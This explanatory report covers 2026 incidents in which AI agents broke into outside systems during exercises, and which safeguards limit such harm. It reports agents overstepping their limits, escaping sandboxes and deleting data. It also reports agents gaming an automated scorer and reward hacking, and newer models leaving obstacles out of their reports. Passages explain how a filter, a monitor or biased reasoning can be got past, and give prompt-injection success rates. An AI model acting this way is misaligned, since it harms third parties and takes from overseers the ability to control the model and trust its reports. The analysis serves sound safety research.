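The three models that broke into strangers' systems during an exercise would probably need different precautions. If Irregular built another exercise with the same fault and each model behaved as it did in the replays, a notice on the outside systems forbidding access would usually make Opus 4.7 hold back. The research model would probably withdraw soon after its target disappeared if it could do so without penalty. Better evidence that the internet is real would do little to restrain Opus 4.7, and little to restrain Mythos 5 unless the evidence was conclusive.

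This forecast has gaps because Anthropic has not reported trying every change on every model. An offer of a way out might have stopped Mythos 5 too. The three models also faced different exercises, so the differences in their behavior could come from the exercises rather than the models. Only Opus 4.7 encountered a company with the same name as its target, and it made the same mistake about that company in four separate runs.

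Anthropic partly separated the effect of the model from the effect of the situation by putting other models in the same positions. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, always declined the next step at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Opus 5 almost never declined at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours, while the older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Both the model and the situation therefore matter, since two models behave very differently in the same position, and one model can be among the safest in one position and among the worst in another.

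These results also count against a hope Anthropic cautiously raised in July, that more advanced models respond better to signs that a target is real. The even newer Claude Mythos 5.1 did decline at all three decision points in roughly 75% to 85% of replays. But each of these tests covered only one turn of a session that another model had begun, so Anthropic does not treat them as reliable measures of what the newer models would do on their own.

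### A handful of incidents and 82% of runs

In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found intrusions in six of them, or about one in 23,500. The review missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe as these four. Its assessment leaves out an incident that AISI had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Anthropic later disclosed more unintended actions, including the false murder tip, but considers them less serious.

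For the September assessment, Anthropic built a replication, a capture-the-flag exercise that was set on a realistic simulated internet and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

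The rate for Mythos 5 in the replication is about 19,000 times the rate in the July review, but the two do not conflict, because the review averaged over all sorts of tests while the replication put a model in the worst situation every time. If all 141,006 runs in the review had used Mythos 5, and it had done harm 82% of the time when it met an impossible task with an open connection, about seven such runs would have been enough to produce six intrusions. The runs involved several models, so this only illustrates how a very low average can hide a very high rate in one rare situation.

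Neither number measures how often an ordinary user's agent will do something similar. The July runs were all security tests in which Anthropic had told the model to attack something, and the company thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use. In the replication, another AI model created each scenario and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates. Anthropic also does not know how often agents in real use face impossible tasks or unclear permissions.

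It also warns against reading much into the models' exact order, and the two-percentage-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to mean anything in a test of this size.

A more awkward problem is that the models in the replication were right that something was fake. Mythos 5 had written this in every run in which it did severe harm. In 76% of these runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took whoever it met there for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. One could therefore argue that in a third of the runs the newer models simply recognized the test and did nothing wrong.

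Anthropic does not accept this defence in full, because a model may be unable to tell a simulation from the real thing. In a real setting, the risk from a model that takes "this is a simulation" as permission is roughly

P(harm | real) = P(concludes simulated | real) × P(harm | concludes simulated)

The replication gives some idea of the second factor but cannot measure the first, because nothing in it was real. The first factor is what failed in the incidents involving Mythos 5 and the research model. The formula also leaves out models like Opus 4.7, which did harm without concluding that anything was simulated. In the replication, the newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did reach that conclusion. This is better evidence of improvement than the overall percentages.

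Anthropic also tested the models on coding and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment an agent is supposed to work in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on this test, although its chart shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. The tasks were unrelated to hacking, so the claim that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use depends partly on how often users set tasks that an agent cannot finish within its limits.

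### What outside investigators have found

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models, designed the experiments and wrote both accounts. It has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can check its interpretation. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks.

METR has since published two other reports on Anthropic, but neither is that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. The second, from November, is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.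 METR does not seem to have published its findings on the four intrusions yet.

Outsiders have already revised the explanation of one intrusion, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents security tasks, many of them impossible, in which they had to capture a flag by exploiting a specified flaw. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the agents were not after the test's answers, although media accounts commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat. The METR and Redwood inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of starting to communicate. But they thought an automated scorer would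 read their transcripts and reject a flag captured in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, sorted 100 of the agents by their written reasoning. It found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not check this sorting in detail and think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Better evidence for the revised motive is that the agents already had the flags. If that motive is right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would have made little difference. OpenAI was not running the check that the agents feared. If the agents had known this, they might have left Hugging Face alone, though they would presumably still have cheated.

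## Which safeguards work whatever the cause and which do not

Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the exercises had really had no internet connection, as the prompts claimed. Removing the connection stops a model from reaching outside systems whether it is misinformed or reckless. Telling a model that it may quit helps only if it went wrong because it had no option to quit.

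For a single harmful call, with m again standing for the cause, the chance of a lasting loss is:

P(lasting loss | m) = P(call | m) × P(call runs | call, m) × P(no recovery | call runs, m)

Instructions and training change how often the model writes the call, so they have to suit the cause. Permissions and test copies change the chance that the call runs on a live system, and backups change the chance that nobody can undo its effects. A safeguard works whatever the cause if the probability it changes is the same for every cause. Some safeguards nearly meet this condition, while others only appear to.

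### Limits between the call and its effect

If Crane's token had only allowed editing web domains, Railway's software would have rejected the request to delete the volume, whether the agent was malicious or careless. Narrow credentials require somebody to work out in advance what each job needs, and agents will more often get stuck halfway. They fail when the agent can also get hold of a broader credential, as it could at PocketOS. They also don't prevent harm within their own scope, since an agent with a token for domains could still take a company's website offline.

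Keeping test systems apart from live ones has the best experimental support. It prevented every loss of live data when Wang and colleagues reconstructed the SaaStr deletion. However, somebody has to keep the test system up to date, and some faults will show up only on the live one. The separation also has to be complete, which it wasn't for the Reddit developer, whose test copy contained links to live folders.

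A sandbox separates the agent from most of the computer it runs on. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases in Full Access Mode, which runs the model without a sandbox. While trying to change a setting for a temporary directory, the model wiped the home directory, where people keep most of their files. Ana's script with the misspelled name went wrong in much the same way. OpenAI called the deletions an honest mistake and steered users towards safer permission modes. That advice would be just as good if the model had deleted the files deliberately. OpenAI was already watching for such failures, since its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report on the model, has a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data.

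With reversible deletion, the system keeps deleted files for a while in case somebody wants them back, as Dropbox did with Baude's lecture notes. This takes up storage and keeps confidential files after their owner wants them gone. Reversible deletion fails if the agent can also purge the old versions. A mail program can hold an email for a few minutes so that somebody can cancel it, but after delivery the sender can't reliably call it back. The same is true of a false tip to the police, like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted.

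A backup is independent if nothing the agent can do to the original also affects the copy. PocketOS's ordinary backups were not independent, because they were in the volume that the agent deleted. Independent backups require storage and some practice at restoring them. According to TV4, the main problem when Mastiff lost a season was that its backup failed, and a working backup would have saved the edit whether an employee or an agent deleted it. But a backup doesn't contain anything done since the last copy, and it can't undo a leak.

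Human approval is the only one of these limits that can stop an email from going to the wrong person, because someone reads the email before it is sent. But approval takes time, and people get used to saying yes. Suppose Ana's agent asks her to approve 100 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one about every 100 days, and by then she has probably stopped reading the requests. If the agent asks only about irreversible actions, and it is like those in Anthropic's sample, where 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, she will get less than one request a day on average and might read it. She would still miss irreversible actions that look harmless, such as clearing out a test folder full of links.

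The approval also has to come from the right person. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, Natalie twice approved the reset of an email account that wasn't hers. Professional reviewers also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged some of the practice tasks the company uses in training, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer.

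A ban in the prompt affects only what the model attempts, though people often list it alongside these limits. The PocketOS agent broke rules that it could later recite.

Anthropic admits that its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Two layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but may both fail as often as one time in ten if a single fault can break them. The Reddit developer had a test copy and a Git repository, but the same cleanup damaged the live files and the repository because they were on the same computer.

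### When blocking a command is not enough

The strongest case for the rejoinder is the hypothetical model in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. A simple block on destructive commands should stop that model only if it was confused, because a confused model has no particular reason to carry on after a refusal, while one determined to finish would look for a way around it.

Suppose that a filter catches a share q of harmful attempts and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

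1 − qᵏ

If a filter catches 95% of attempts, an agent that tries once gets through 5% of the time. If attempts are independent, an agent that tries 20 times gets through at least once 64% of the time. The protection a filter gives depends on how often the agent tries again, which depends on the cause of its behavior. In practice, attempts aren't independent. Repeating a refused command will usually fail again, but a capable model may learn something from each refusal.

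Anthropic has some evidence of this difference from the 2026 intrusions. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode was not part of those exercises, but the company tested it afterwards and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic saw only fairly simple variations in these further attempts and thinks the check would still have been broadly successful against Mythos 5.

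The research model rarely continued its attack after a denial, so a check that detected the attack would usually have stopped it. But the session looked much like an ordinary security exercise, and the check had instructions not to block those. Anthropic thinks the check might not have prevented the harm.

A safeguard can limit how many attempts a persistent agent gets. Auto mode lets the agent choose another action after a denial, but after three denials in a row it asks the user what to do. A newer monitor, which Anthropic built for its tests after the intrusions, allows only one attempt to leave the test environment. It blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so a false alarm ends a legitimate task. Anthropic doesn't use the auto-mode check in its security tests because it would flag too much of what the models are supposed to do there.

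Whether a check works can also depend on the cause if the check reads the model's reasoning. An Anthropic monitor that reviews sessions afterwards would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor is itself a language model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated and therefore harmless. Without that reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, but an honest misunderstanding stated just as confidently would presumably have had the same effect.

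Narrow credentials and independent backups hold up better against persistence because they don't have to recognise harm. A token that only allows editing domains won't delete a volume, however many times an agent tries. But the cause still matters, because any barrier may have an undiscovered flaw, and a capable model that keeps trying may find it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment through a flaw that nobody had known about. An agent that had merely confused two folders would have been very unlikely to find that flaw.

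### Telling the model more

Clearer instructions help when a model went wrong because its instructions were unclear. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions an experiment by Singh, who told Gemini 3 Pro to use only one particular tool and then corrupted the tool. The model used something else, which looked like deliberate deception. When Singh's instructions also covered what to do if the tool didn't work, the behaviour disappeared.

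Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general, but it often put the answers to the practice questions in the prompt. It stopped when the harness required it to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers concluded that the original behaviour was poor judgement, since a model set on cheating could have filled in the check and carried on.

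The wording of a limit may also matter. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it has reached must be simulated. Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, which none of the four exercises had done. This should help most with a model like Opus 4.7, which held back when a banner or note denied it access. It would help less with Mythos 5, on which a reminder of the rules lost its effect within a few turns.

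Permission to give up addresses another cause. The research model abandoned its task when Anthropic offered to let it quit without penalty, and Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge can be solved before they run it. Outside tests, nobody can guarantee that a task can be done. Ana, for example, doesn't know whether her agent can repair her website until it has tried.

An agent that is allowed to give up will also give up when it shouldn't. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 18.6% of the cases it found, the model had invented an excuse to give up. OpenAI faces the same trade-off. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes how hard it is to keep a model within the scope of its task without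 making it lazy. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release Astra 6.1, which was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying in scope and at reporting what it had done.

### Training on tasks that can be cheated

Much of a model's later training consists of automatically scored practice tasks. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to get the points without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. To study how this affects a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of the company's practice tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring.

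Anthropic also gave the model a simplified, simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task it couldn't complete honestly. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. The cheating had therefore generalised from practice tasks to much more serious behaviour. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause such an attack, but it doesn't establish that reward hacking caused the real one.

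The remedy is to repair the practice tasks, which is slow. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. In April it stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults. Even so, Anthropic thinks remaining faults may have contributed to the intrusions.

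### Two branches of one model

Anthropic can also add practice tasks that teach restraint. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. To measure the effect, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. It then compared this branch with the released Mythos 5, which came from the same copy. A language model graded how biased the reasoning of each was in 12 staged scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10.

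| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 midway through training, where the branches separate | 5.2 |
| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |

The score fell by 1.1 points in the released model and by 2.4 points in the branch with the additional tasks. Because the two branches share a starting point, comparing them gives much better evidence about training than comparing two separate models. The score still comes from staged scenarios, however. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 score below 2 on the same scale, yet both did severe harm in about a third of runs when Anthropic recreated the intrusions.

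Anthropic had early versions of such tasks while training Mythos 5, and trained one version of the model with them and one without. It had doubts about the tasks' quality, some weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and hardly any evidence that they would help. The version trained without them, which was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions, did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

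Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for laziness, and thinks that omitting them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. Anthropic does not say that the branch with a score of 2.8 is the version it held back, so we can't infer from that score how the held-back version would have behaved on the open internet. The choice looked better at the time, when Anthropic was weighing a small difference on the available tests against an improvement that employees noticed every day. Those tests did not include the situation in which the difference might have mattered.

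### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues use training to try to give the model better reasons for behaving well. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a dilemma resembling the blackmail test and behaves acceptably, but this reduced misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also explains its decision in terms of its values reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI behaves well in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to account for most of the improvement.

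The same was true of the advice conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. They also trained a small model on documents about the constitution, and the benefit survived a later round of training by reward, though that round used only tasks meant to make the model harmless. Anthropic ran a separate project in which AI agents devised training fixes for ten alignment failures, but it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other kinds of task.

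Kutasov and colleagues say their methods don't replace good reward-based training, and they don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating. A model that has never learned how to act in a dilemma needs additional training, but one that has learned to cheat has to unlearn that behavior.

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can also hide a problem without solving it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training lowers the rate of misbehaviour on the test but may not improve behaviour in other situations, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that any remaining misbehaviour is then harder for developers to detect. Training on the advice conversations did improve behaviour in other situations, but the researchers can't explain all their results, such as why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content.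 A developer who fixes an incident by training therefore has to test the model in situations that do not resemble the incident.

### OpenAI's figures on destructive actions

OpenAI trains its models to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the percentage of misaligned outcomes for two models working in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files.

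| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The policy is only text in the prompt and cannot block any action, yet in these tests it eliminated the older model's destructive actions and cut its unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Instructions can be very effective with a model that has learned to follow them. With Astra there was less to prevent, and the policy did not reduce data leaks.

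The two models differ in many ways, so the table can't show which part of Astra's training helped. Every task also had a safe way to finish it, whereas the intrusions happened when models had run out of legitimate options. Two of OpenAI's other tests are closer to that situation. In one, the model meets a barrier it should respect, such as an access error. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In the other, the model works on extremely hard security problems with a tempting shortcut available. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

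OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. In OpenAI's simulation of Astra working on its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, roughly as the PocketOS agent did.

The newest report is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). As quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, it found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. When an agent doesn't mention an obstacle, its user has no chance to ask how it got past it. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good scores somewhat harder to interpret.

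Training against planted instructions has made measurable progress too. The security company Gray Swan gave attackers up to 15 attempts per scenario to redirect an agent with text hidden in what it read. They succeeded in 27.0% of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. How well training works as a safeguard depends on the company that does it, and other developers' models can do far worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in a later set of Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 64.7% of the time. In the same tests, the rate of reward hacking was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

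### Causes and safeguards

In the table below, M marks entries based on measurements and R marks those based on reasoning. The measurements come from staged tests, often of a single model. Most entries for limits outside the model are based on reasoning, but the reasoning is short, because a service that lacks permission to do something will reject the request regardless of who makes it. The table omits OpenAI's confirmation policy because its results are not separated by cause.

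| Safeguard | Agent misread the situation | Agent assumed it had permission | Agent was determined to finish | Agent followed planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Works (R) | Works (R) | Works if no broader credential is in reach (R) | Works if no broader credential is in reach (R) |
| Separate test and live systems | Works (M) | Works (R) | Works while the boundary holds (R) | Works while the boundary holds (R) |
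| Reversible deletion and independent backups | Limit the loss (R) | Limit the loss (R) | Limit the loss if out of the agent's reach (R) | Limit the loss if out of the agent's reach (R) |
| Human approval of irreversible acts | Works if the person reads the request (R) | Works if the person reads the request (R) | Weaker, since the agent may argue its case (R) | Weaker, since the request may mislead (R) |
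| Automatic block that lets the agent continue | Works (R) | Usually ended the attack (M) | Agent often tried again (M) | Agent may try again (R) |
| More facts about the situation | Works if they include the consequence (M) | Hardly any effect (M) | Works only if conclusive (M) | Little effect (R) |
| Explicit limits on authority | Little effect (R) | Works (M) | Works briefly (M) | Uncertain (R) |
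| Permission to give up | Little effect (R) | Little effect (R) | Worked on the one model tested (M) | Little effect (R) |
| Training | Uncertain (R) | Uncertain (R) | Reduces the behaviour (M) | Fewer attacks succeed on newer models (M) |
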